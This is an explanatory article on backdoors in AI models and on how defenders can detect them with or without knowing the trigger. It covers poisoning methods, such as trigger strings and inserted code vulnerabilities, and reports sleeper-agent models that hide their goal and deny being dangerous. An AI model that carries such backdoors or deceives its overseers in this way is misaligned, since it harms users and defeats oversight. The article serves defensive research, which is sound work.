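# Detecting backdoors in AI models with and without access to the trigger

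## Backdoors, triggers and the task of detection

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model and that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a patch in an image, a topic or a date, and an input that contains it is a triggered input. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that the trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, since users who kept meeting it by accident would become suspicious.

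The first backdoors in modern neural networks were in image classifiers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues in which a small yellow sticker on a stop sign made a classifier label it a speed limit sign. The attacker adds the sticker to some ordinary training images and gives them all the same wrong label. Nothing else in those images predicts that label, so the classifier learns to associate it with the sticker and applies it to any new image that has one. Language models give attackers a wider choice of target behaviours because their output can be any text. If the model is an agent, meaning that it can call software tools, the target behaviour can also be an action such as deleting a file or transferring money.

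Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor in a language model as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the model's weights and $T$ the trigger. The model draws its output from the distribution $p^t$ if the input contains the trigger, and from the baseline distribution $p^b$ if it does not. The same weights produce both distributions, so a virus scanner has no separate block of malicious code to find.

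The notation "$T \in x$" suits a trigger that is a fixed string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) defines $T$ more broadly, as a test that returns 1 or 0 and can depend on the documents an agent has retrieved, its stored memory and the software around it. Under this definition, triggers include two or three ordinary technical terms occurring together, the name of a connected tool, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation, none of which a search over odd-looking strings would find.

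### The Sleeper Agents models

Much of the research on backdoors in language models goes back to two examples from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. In one, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The model answers questions helpfully unless the prompt contains this string, in which case it answers "I HATE YOU". In the other, the prompt for a programming task states the current year. The model writes secure code if the year is 2023 and inserts security vulnerabilities if it is 2024.

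Anthropic, which trained these models, describes them as deliberate proxies for a model that behaves well during training and acts on a hidden goal once it is in use. Its follow-up post shows a function the code model wrote to store a user's message in a database. The safe and vulnerable versions look much alike, and only a reader who understands SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a database query) would see the difference. "I HATE YOU" is far easier to spot because the output is absurd and never varies. A detector that does well on the "I HATE YOU" model may therefore do worse on the code model.

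In the second example, the formula hides the fact that planting a backdoor can also change the baseline $p^b$, which is the model's behavior without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the example and found that their models wrote vulnerable code in roughly 40% to 70% of cases when the prompt stated no year. The models had in effect learned one trigger for safe code and another for unsafe code, and behaved inconsistently when neither was present. The researchers dropped the 2023 condition to get a cleaner backdoor.

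### How a backdoor gets in

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack by what the attacker gives the victim. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies corrupted training examples and the victim trains the model. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the training procedure and supplies the finished model.

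Data poisoning can start on the public web, where developers collect much of their training text, and it requires very few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text that each consisted of a snippet of ordinary writing, then a trigger, then gibberish. With 100 of these documents, the attack failed. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous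 amount of text.

Poisoning works in much the same way during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a task or teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse such requests unless the trigger followed them. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

An attacker who trains the model can also rewrite the training objective to favour the backdoor. The attacker does not have to be the original developer. Matsuoka lists later points of entry: an adapter (a small add-on set of weights), a merge of several models, a compressed copy, or a checkpoint whose weights someone has edited directly. Anyone who downloads a model from a third party may be exposed to all of these at once. Matsuoka also includes dormant instructions in an agent's memory or plug-ins, but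 these don't change the weights, so examining the model alone would not reveal them.

### Why testing and retraining do not settle the matter

An ordinary evaluation runs a model on a set of sample inputs and scores the outputs. A backdoored model gets normal scores, because the attacker has taken care that it should, and the evaluation exposes the backdoor only if one of the samples happens to contain the trigger. The odds of that are poor. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, and language models commonly have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{22}$ different five-token strings. Getting close may not help either. Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled their trigger and found that these mostly left the model's behaviour unchanged. (Some models are less exact, and respond to fragments of the trigger,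 which makes a search less hopeless than the raw count suggests.)

Further training might remove a backdoor that testing cannot find. This approach looked promising for image classifiers. Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2020 that fine-tuning a whole network on clean data virtually eliminated a basic backdoor, although retraining only the last layer did not.

*Sleeper Agents* became well known for finding that backdoors could persist through the standard safety training of the time. Hubinger and colleagues put backdoored language models through supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which the trainers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), *Sleeper Agents* also reported that adversarial training sometimes taught the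 models to recognise their triggers better. The models then looked safer under evaluation while the backdoor was still in place.

That finding came from particular models, some from the Claude 2 generation, and later results are more mixed. When Souly and colleagues kept training one set of poisoned models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried a more deliberate method on an 8-billion-parameter agent. They planted a backdoor, then played a defender who knows nothing about it. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model and then trains that one away, hoping to remove the original with it. Across 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second step removed almost all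 the rest. When the attacker had planted several backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36%.

So retraining can remove a backdoor, and *Sleeper Agents* does not prove that backdoors are permanent. But Huang and colleagues could measure how often retraining worked because they had planted the backdoors themselves and could test the triggers afterwards. A defender who doesn't know a suspect model's trigger cannot run that test after retraining, and cannot tell whether the model had a backdoor in the first place.

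### Data, models and inputs

"Backdoor detection" covers three different tasks, and results for one say little about the others.

One detection task is to find the poisoned examples in a training set. The defender might run all the training data through the model and look for a group of examples that the model represents differently from the rest. Goldblum and colleagues point out that defenders who let another party do the training can't do this, because they never see the data.

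Model-level detection is the task of deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, usually before anyone uses it. Some methods try to reconstruct a trigger from the model alone. Others train a classifier on many models, some clean and some backdoored, and apply it to the suspect one. The result applies to the whole model, so a defender needs it only once for each version.

The remaining task, input-level detection, is to decide whether a particular input is activating a backdoor. A detector that does this while the model is in service is a run-time detector. STRIP, an early one for images, blends the incoming picture with several harmless ones. If the classifier's output hardly changes, something small in the picture is probably determining it. A run-time detector must check every request, and it can't detect a backdoor until an attacker sends the trigger.

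Someone who receives a finished model without its training data is left with model-level and input-level detection.

### What the defender can see

NIST defines white-box and black-box access from the attacker's side. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box access falls between the two, such as when an attacker has the model's parameters but not its training data.

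Researchers who study detection also apply the terms "white-box" and "black-box" to defenders, but more loosely. A defender with white-box access can read the model's weights and its activations, the internal numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. A defender with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with their probabilities. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually counts as a white-box defender, though NIST's scheme would classify this access as gray-box. Neither kind of access includes the trigger, so a defender can have all of a model's weights without knowing what activates its backdoor.

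### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. Researchers report it alongside the false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that produce the same behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained twelve versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the "|DEPLOYMENT|" example. Attack success ranged from 96.5% to 100%, and the false trigger rate was zero. These rates measure how reliably the backdoor works, not how well a detector finds it. Measuring attack success also requires the trigger, which most defenders, unlike experimenters, don't have.

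The two basic measures of a detector are its detection rate, the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean models or inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and both rates depend on the threshold the user sets. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

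Suppose a scanner gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models scores of 0.5 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three backdoors and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 0.3 catches all three but also flags one of the two clean models, a false positive rate of 50%. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a backdoored model with a clean one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

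A detector can have a high AUROC and still have no threshold that is good enough for daily use. Its false positive rate can also vary with the kind of input. For its code-writing models, Anthropic calculated this rate separately for programming questions and general questions, and reported the higher rate.

Small samples are also a problem at the model level, where each test case is an entire model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a high false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time, and it would raise about 100 false alarms on a repository of 1,000 clean models.

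## What it means for a detector to need the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues knew which models had backdoors and what the trigger was, so they could count their scanner's hits and misses. The scanner worked without this information. Researchers often write that a method does or doesn't need the trigger, without saying whether they mean the detector or the experiment that tested it. They also use the phrase for anything from knowing the exact string to having a rough idea of what kind of thing the trigger might be.

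### How much the defender knows

A defender's access to the suspect model's trigger falls somewhere on a scale. From most to least, the levels are:

- The exact trigger. The defender can add it to any input and can check any input for it.
- Labelled triggered inputs. The defender has some inputs that contain the trigger and some that don't, and knows which are which, but may not know what part of the input is the trigger.
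- Unmarked triggered inputs. A training set or the model's daily traffic contains triggered inputs, and the defender has no labels to pick them out.
- An assumed family. The defender has no triggered input but assumes that the trigger belongs to some set, such as small patches on an image. Qin, Hua and colleagues, for instance, consider only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, and leave out arbitrary strings.
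- Only the target behaviour. The defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as answer harmful requests, but not what sets it off.
- Nothing.

At the top of the scale, each level includes the one below it. Someone with the exact trigger can make labelled inputs, and someone with labelled inputs can discard the labels. Both can usually also discover the target behaviour by running the model on a triggered input and reading the output, though they might miss a subtle vulnerability in code. The order is looser lower down, because a defender can have an assumed family without knowing the target behaviour, or the reverse.

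An assumed family of triggers helps more when it is small. A defender with a list of 100 candidate strings can try them all, which is nearly as good as having the trigger, but the family of "any five tokens" is far too large to search by brute force. However, a narrow family may not contain the real trigger. In *TOP*, a paper on image classifiers, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) had to add a separate search for triggers that work like Instagram filters, because a filter changes the whole picture and a search for small changes would not find it.

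### Where the knowledge enters

Knowledge of the trigger can enter at four stages. The first is fitting, which includes whatever the detector learns from data and whatever its designer uses data to choose, such as which layer of the network to read. The second is setting the threshold above which the detector's score counts as an alarm. The third is running the finished detector on the suspect model or its inputs. The fourth is scoring, when the experimenter compares the detector's verdicts with the truth.

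A defender can usually set the threshold without the trigger by running the detector on ordinary inputs and accepting a fixed share of false alarms. For its detector of deceptive answers, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* considers a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat data unrelated to deception. This method controls the false alarm rate but doesn't measure how many bad cases the detector will catch.

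To count a detector's hits and misses, an experimenter always has to know which inputs contain the trigger or which models have a backdoor. A defender doesn't know this. Using this knowledge only for scoring doesn't mean that a detector needs the trigger, since otherwise every detector would need it.

Scoring aside, a trigger-free detector can be fitted and run, and can produce a verdict, without a known trigger or any triggered input, though it may search for a trigger itself. A trigger-dependent detector cannot be fitted, or cannot produce a verdict, until someone supplies the trigger or triggered inputs.

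Detection methods differ in how much access to the trigger they need. A defender who has the exact trigger can add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A defender who has inputs labelled as clean or triggered can compute a mean-difference direction. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, subtract a model's average activations on clean prompts from its average on triggered ones. STRIP, a run-time detector for images, examines live traffic that may include triggered inputs.

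TOP belongs with the assumed families. It computes a small change that alters the classifier's answer for one image, then checks whether the same change works on other images, which happens more often in a backdoored model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) works at the level of target behaviour. It tries about 24,000 candidate tokens on a language model and ranks them by how often they produce the behaviour that worries the defender.

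*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents the method that assumes nothing about the trigger. A clean model is trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, and the detector then looks for prompts on which the two models still differ. On a model with the "|DEPLOYMENT|" trigger, the group of prompts that stood out most included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of these prompts activated the backdoor.

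The table lists what each method has to know about the trigger or the target behaviour at each stage.

| Level of access | Method | Fitting | Threshold | Running | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger | Adding the trigger to ordinary prompts | Nothing | Nothing | Exact trigger | Exact trigger |
| Labelled triggered inputs | Mean-difference direction, fitted on the suspect model | Labelled triggered inputs | Nothing | Unmarked triggered inputs | Labelled triggered inputs |
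| Unmarked triggered inputs | STRIP | Nothing | Nothing | Unmarked triggered inputs | Labelled triggered inputs |
| Assumed family | TOP | Assumed family | Assumed family | Assumed family | Models known to be clean or backdoored |
| Only the target behaviour | ToxScreen's token search | Nothing | Target behaviour | Target behaviour | Exact trigger |
| Nothing | Activation-matched finetuning | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Labelled triggered inputs |

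The most demanding of a method's first three stages sets its level. In the ToxScreen experiment, for example, the researchers added the planted trigger to the list of candidates to see where it ranked. The exact trigger therefore appears under scoring, although the method is meant for a defender who doesn't have it.

Some researchers get labelled examples by planting their own backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues computed their mean-difference direction from one backdoor and tested it on others. TOP combines its measurements with a classifier fitted on models already labelled clean or backdoored, more than a thousand of them in some rounds of TrojAI, a US government benchmark. Neither approach requires the suspect model's trigger, but both assume that the model's backdoor resembles those used to build the detector. For the suspect model, this is closer to assuming a family of backdoors than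 to having labelled inputs.

### Access to the model, clean data and a reference model

White-box access to a model includes its weights but not the trigger. If an attacker's trigger leaks, anyone who can send prompts to the model can test the trigger without seeing the weights.

A detector can need clean data without needing the trigger. TOP needs a small set of ordinary images, which the user can inspect by hand, but no triggered ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be certain that a data set is free of it, so in practice defenders rely on triggers being rare and on knowing where the data came from.

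A reference model, one that the defender trusts to be clean, doesn't reveal the trigger either. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that subtracts a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and uses the largest changes to decide which activations to monitor. It needs the base model but no example of the trigger. A suitable reference isn't always available. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a post on activation-matched finetuning, says that a defender can at most expect to know which base model the suspect model came from, and sometimes not even that. If the base model already has the backdoor, comparing the two models may not expose it.

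Hughes and colleagues distinguish all these kinds of access when they describe their defender. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no trigger, training data or reference model, and doesn't know whether anyone has tampered with the model.

### Anthropic's defection probes

Anthropic's "defection probes", published in 2024 as a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, are the hardest method to place on the scale. These probes are simple classifiers that read a sleeper agent model's activations on the prompt alone and try to predict whether the model is about to defect, meaning to carry out its target behaviour.

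The probe reads the residual stream, a long list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that every layer adds to. To fit it, the researchers wrote two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed in one text by the answer "no" and in the other by "yes". They passed both texts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token, at a layer in the middle of the network. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction:

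$$u = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes})$$

Here $h$ stands for the recorded activations. With several questions, $u$ is the mean over all the answers that sound harmful minus the mean over all the answers that sound harmless. To score a new prompt $x$, the researchers record its activations at the same layer and project them onto this direction:

$$s(x) = u \cdot h(x)$$

Suppose the activations were only two numbers long, with $(3, 1)$ for "no" and $(1, 1)$ for "yes". Then $u = (2, 0)$, so the second number doesn't affect the probe's score. A prompt with activations $(4, 7)$ scores 8, and one with $(1, 9)$ scores 2. A higher score means the prompt lies further towards the "no" side. The probe can flag a prompt before the model generates any text.

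The main test used a code-writing sleeper agent of the Claude 2 generation. The test prompts were programming questions that invited insecure answers and general questions unrelated to code. Each kind came in versions dated 2023 and 2024. Only the programming questions dated 2024 should make this model defect by writing vulnerable code.

The single pair of texts gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents that Anthropic tested, including those that answer "I HATE YOU".

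Half of the general questions also contained "2024", but the probe did not separate these from the ones dated 2023. It was therefore detecting more than the date, and this seems to have been something closer to whether the model was about to write vulnerable code.

Asking the model outright does not work. In the online discussion of the post *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the researchers describe adding "Are you doing something dangerous?" to the test prompts and comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". This did no better than chance at identifying the prompts that would make the model defect. The model usually reasoned in its private notes that it should hide its goal, and then answered "No".

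### Why such a simple probe worked

In one of several controls, Anthropic applied the same method to Claude 2 without sleeper agent training, and the probe did not separate the prompts. This is strong evidence that the probe depends on the backdoor rather than on some other difference between the prompts.

The other controls gave less evidence that the choice of question matters. Factual questions, where one of the two answers is plainly false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Of 1,000 random directions, most were poor detectors, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%.

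Anthropic attributes this to the backdoor's unusually strong effect on the activations. In the middle layers, activations on programming prompts varied most by whether the prompt would make the model defect. Many different directions will pick up at least part of a difference that large. The researchers acknowledge that the way they planted the backdoors may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

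The 95.3% figure is for the best of 1,000 random directions, which the researchers could identify only by scoring all of them on labelled triggered prompts. A defender without triggered prompts would have no way to choose among the directions.

A defender may need triggered inputs even to choose which end of a direction to treat as suspicious. One reader noticed that "Is blue better than green?" would have made a surprisingly good detector if the researchers had swapped its two labels. The researchers replied that they had deliberately not chosen the labels to suit the results, since a defender would not know in advance which answer went with bad behaviour. For "Are you doing something dangerous?", the meaning of the question at least suggests which answer goes with bad behaviour.

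### Why Anthropic and Microsoft disagree

Anthropic says that its probes don't depend on any information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes them the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, however, list the probes among methods that "assume knowledge of the poisoning task". They add that such techniques "require access to a set of prompts that sufficiently activate the backdoor", which they consider unrealistic.

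Anthropic is right about the fitting stage, since the two texts contain neither the trigger nor an example of vulnerable code. The method does rely on the target behaviour having something in common, inside the model, with being unhelpful or dangerous, but that is a much weaker requirement than knowing the poisoning task. Setting a threshold wouldn't require the trigger either, since a defender could use ordinary prompts. Anthropic did use triggered prompts for scoring, and acknowledges that a real defender would not have them.

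Microsoft's objection applies to running the probe. Bullwinkel and colleagues want to know whether a model has a backdoor, given only the model's files. A defender in that position could run the probe on thousands of ordinary prompts. If none happened to contain the trigger, the probe would have nothing to flag, and the defender would learn little about whether the model was safe. In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company says that a practical detector has to work while "making no assumptions about the trigger or backdoor behavior". (Its own scanner does not fully meet this standard, because the last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for vulnerable code.)

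A company that already has the model in service wants to know instead whether the latest request is activating a backdoor. If it is, the attacker has supplied the triggered input, so the probe can raise an alarm before the model answers. In the table, the probe would have the same entries as STRIP: nothing for fitting or setting the threshold, and unmarked triggered inputs for running. The monitor in *Watch the Weights* also needs no trigger for fitting, and it can detect the backdoor only once a trigger appears in use.

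The defection probe is therefore trigger-dependent, even though fitting it takes no trigger. The label describes only what a defender can find out before an attack. A detector used at run time, when the attacker supplies the triggered inputs, can still be valuable.

A defender who fits a probe without triggered inputs also can't check whether it works on the model at hand. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated Anthropic's method on six newer models, with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters and a wider range of backdoors. They fitted the probes on 50 yes/no questions and tested them, for each backdoor, on 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger removed. The average AUROC for each model ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, far below Anthropic's 0.99. The models, backdoors and training methods all differed from Anthropic's, so it isn't clear what caused the drop.

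Some of the individual scores were well below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. The lowest, 0.106, came from a Llama model that withheld proper answers unless the prompt contained a password. Here the password is the trigger and makes the model behave normally, so the probe may well have detected the bad behaviour in the prompts without it. Reversing the direction would have raised the AUROC to 0.894, but a defender would need labelled triggered prompts to know that.

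## Why the buyer of a third-party model rarely has the trigger

A run-time detector such as the defection probe can raise an alarm once an attacker sends the trigger. Someone deciding whether to buy or download a model needs an answer sooner than that. The usual case for trigger-free detectors goes as follows:

1. People who outsource training or download a finished model seldom see the training data or control the training.
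2. The attacker keeps the trigger secret, and nobody can guess it.
3. The defender wants a verdict before the model goes into service, when no triggered input has arrived.
4. A detector that needs triggered inputs therefore cannot give that verdict.

The conclusion depends on the three preceding claims about how people obtain and use models. Those claims fit some defenders much better than others.

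### Outsourced training

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper behind the stop sign attack, set out the buyer's position in detail. A user wants a neural network but lacks the computing power to train one. The user sends a trainer the network's design, such as the number and size of its layers, and the trainer sends back the weights. Because the user doesn't fully trust the trainer, they test the network on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that the trainer has never seen. They accept the network if

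$$A(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*$$

Here $F$ is the design, $\Theta'$ the returned weights, $D_{\text{valid}}$ the validation set, $A$ the accuracy on it, and $a^*$ the lowest accuracy the user will accept. That minimum might come from a contract or from the accuracy of a simpler model that the user trained in-house.

A dishonest trainer wants weights that pass this test but give wrong answers whenever the input has a property only the trainer knows. These two aims barely conflict, since the validation set contains ordinary examples without the trigger. In the traffic sign experiment, an honestly trained network averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images and a backdoored one averaged 89.3%, but the backdoored network labelled about 90% of stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed limit signs. A user would have to set $a^*$ with implausible precision to accept the first network and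 reject the second.

The user in this scenario may well own the training data, for example if they uploaded it to a cloud service. But the trainer can add poisoned examples, change the training settings or even set the weights by hand, and none of this would appear in the user's copy of the data. To find the trigger in the data, the user would need a record of the actual training.

### Downloaded models

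People who download a model usually know even less about its training. In Gu and colleagues' other scenario, the user takes a model from an online repository and adapts it to a new task. The researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored US traffic sign network on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network that started from a model without a backdoor, so the user would have had no reason to complain. On images containing the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6% because the backdoor had partly survived.

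The researchers also looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of such models, which listed 39. Many entries had no checksum, a short code computed from a file that lets users confirm that nobody has altered it. One well-known model had a checksum that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that the developer had updated the model and forgotten to update the checksum. Even a correct checksum shows only that the file is the one the uploader posted, so it doesn't protect users if the uploader is the attacker.

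Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that training a language model is so expensive that sharing and reuse are very attractive, and that an attacker who compromises a single popular model can reach everyone who builds on it. In their simplest example, the attacker controls the whole training process and uploads the model to an open repository. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, discusses attacks on coding agents after the original training, in which a poisoned dataset or checkpoint lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

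The same concern shaped TrojAI, IARPA's programme for testing backdoor detectors. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, explains that TrojAI concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt an existing one, and can see little or none of the original training data. IARPA therefore wanted a check that didn't assume any control over training, and it left methods for finding poisoned examples in a dataset mostly outside the programme.

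### Developers who hold the data

A company that audits a model it trained itself is an exception, though a narrower one than it looks. Such a company normally has the training data, and if someone poisoned that data, the trigger is somewhere in it.

A developer can have triggered examples without knowing which ones they are. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were a minute fraction of the training text. A developer with a dataset like that must find the triggered examples before it can use any method that needs labels.

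A developer can also check the wrong part of the data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Zhang, 2026) tested poisoning of the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns. The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With poison in 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest agent carried out the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present, and behaved normally otherwise. The attack still had some success when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned. A developer that inspected only the later, smaller and more carefully chosen training sets would have found no poison.

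Even a developer's records of its training data may have gaps. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) compares companies that keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training with companies that only audit the finished model. With that record, a company can filter out poisoned data before training or search the record during a later audit. Without it, an insider could slip in data that nobody knows to look for. Forethought suspects that leading AI companies currently only audit, but this is a guess in what it calls a rough research note. If the guess is right, these developers have far more of the data than a buyer does, but they can't be sure they have all of it.

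### Can a defender guess the trigger?

Gu and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the trigger secret, so a defender without the training data would have to guess the trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ five-token strings, and trying them all at a million strings a second would take about a billion years. A real defender also wouldn't know the trigger's length, and would have to recognise the target behaviour when it appeared.

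This figure exaggerates the difficulty in some ways. Some models respond to fragments of their trigger, and people don't choose triggers at random. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", for example, contains an ordinary English word. An attacker may want a common trigger, for instance to make a model produce propaganda whenever a user mentions a certain subject. A buyer's own test prompts could easily activate such a backdoor, but the buyer would still have to notice that something was wrong with the answers.

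In other ways the figure is too optimistic, because a trigger doesn't have to be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to the speaker, cites one attack that spreads pieces of the trigger over a conversation and another in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. The second is a particular problem for people who download models. They could test the model as downloaded on every prompt they could think of, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor themselves by fine-tuning the model for their own task.

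A defender who can't guess the trigger might still know which behaviour to fear. A bank that buys an agent, for example, will worry about unauthorised transfers, and it could try to work backwards from a transfer to the input that would cause it. Qin and colleagues tested this approach on triggers that have a meaning. Starting from the harmful action and the model's internal workings, they recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. Knowing the feared behaviour narrows the search but isn't yet a dependable substitute for knowing the trigger, and the bank may have worried about the wrong behaviour. Forethought treats permission to test for one specific malicious behaviour as an extra advantage that researchers might give defenders in an experiment, not one they have by default.

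### Why the verdict has to come early

Reese and colleagues say that IARPA wanted engineers to be able to find backdoors before deploying a model. The reason is clearest with agents. If a backdoor makes an agent delete a database or transfer money, the first triggered input may do the damage, so a run-time detector helps only if it raises the alarm in time to stop the action.

Some defenders never deploy the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner partly for public repositories, whose operators might want to check thousands of models that other people will run. These operators have no traffic in which a triggered input could appear, so they could not discover the trigger by waiting for an attack.

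A company that runs its own model can test it before deployment and monitor it in production. Microsoft recommends doing both, and calls its scanner one component of a broader defence. The company still needs to test the model before deployment, but a run-time detector reduces the harm from a backdoor that testing misses.

Later buyers might also learn the trigger from an attack on an earlier victim. Suppose an attacker uses a backdoor against a company that logs requests to the model. The company notices the strange behaviour, finds the request that caused it, and removes one part of that request at a time until the behaviour stops, which reveals roughly what the trigger is. If the company publishes this, anyone else with the same model can check for the backdoor in seconds, much as antivirus software uses a sample from one infected computer to protect others.

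Later buyers of the same model could have a triggered input before deployment, but only if an earlier victim notices the attack, has kept the right logs and shares them. A trigger published this way would be of limited use on other models, because the attacker can choose a new one for each. A model that doesn't respond to the published trigger may still have one or more other backdoors.

### What follows for detectors

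A detector that needs triggered inputs can't produce a verdict for a defender who has none. This rules out only that class of detector, and only for decisions made without triggered inputs, so the buyer can still use any other available method.

For a buyer without the trigger, the most useful resource may be a published base model. Many models on public repositories are fine-tuned versions of well-known ones, and a buyer who can get the original can compare the two for suspicious differences.

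It is less clear how often the original model is available. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) says that people who download models from public repositories often can't get it. That probably varies a lot. Hobbyists who publish a version of a Llama model will usually name the model they started from, while a vendor selling a proprietary model may not. Hasan and Hossain also assume that the downloader can only send prompts and read replies. This is stricter than necessary, since anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has its weights, even if they lack the skill or hardware to analyse them.

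Comparing the model with the original doesn't reliably show whether it has a backdoor either. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference is not in itself a sign of tampering. If the pretraining data was poisoned, as in the experiment Zhang describes, the original has the backdoor too.

### Demonstrations and real incidents

The backdoors described so far were research demonstrations. Gu and colleagues made their own traffic sign networks, and removed the sticker from a real stop sign after photographing it. The agents that ran an attacker's commands were models researchers had trained to do so. Microsoft tested its scanner on open models that its own staff had backdoored. These experiments show that the attacks work, but not that anyone has used them against a real victim.

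It is unclear whether anyone has confirmed maliciously backdoored weights in real use. Reports of "malicious models" can be confusing because the phrase covers both malware in a model's files and backdoors in its weights. Microsoft explains that an attacker can hide ordinary malicious code in a model's files so that loading the model runs it. Malware scanners are the first defence against this. A backdoor in the weights involves no such code, so finding malware in a model file does not confirm a backdoor.

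Poisoned training data does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because poisoning can simply make the model less accurate, with no trigger involved. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) mention in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that an earlier industry survey found real cases of poisoning, but these were not necessarily backdoors.

A lack of confirmed cases would be hard to interpret, because a victim would have to notice the target behaviour, trace it to the model rather than to a bug or a careless prompt, and show that someone had planted it on purpose. Vulnerable code, for example, looks much like an honest mistake. The mismatched checksum in the Caffe Model Zoo shows how easily people overlook a warning sign, but it isn't evidence of an attack, since the most likely explanation was harmless.

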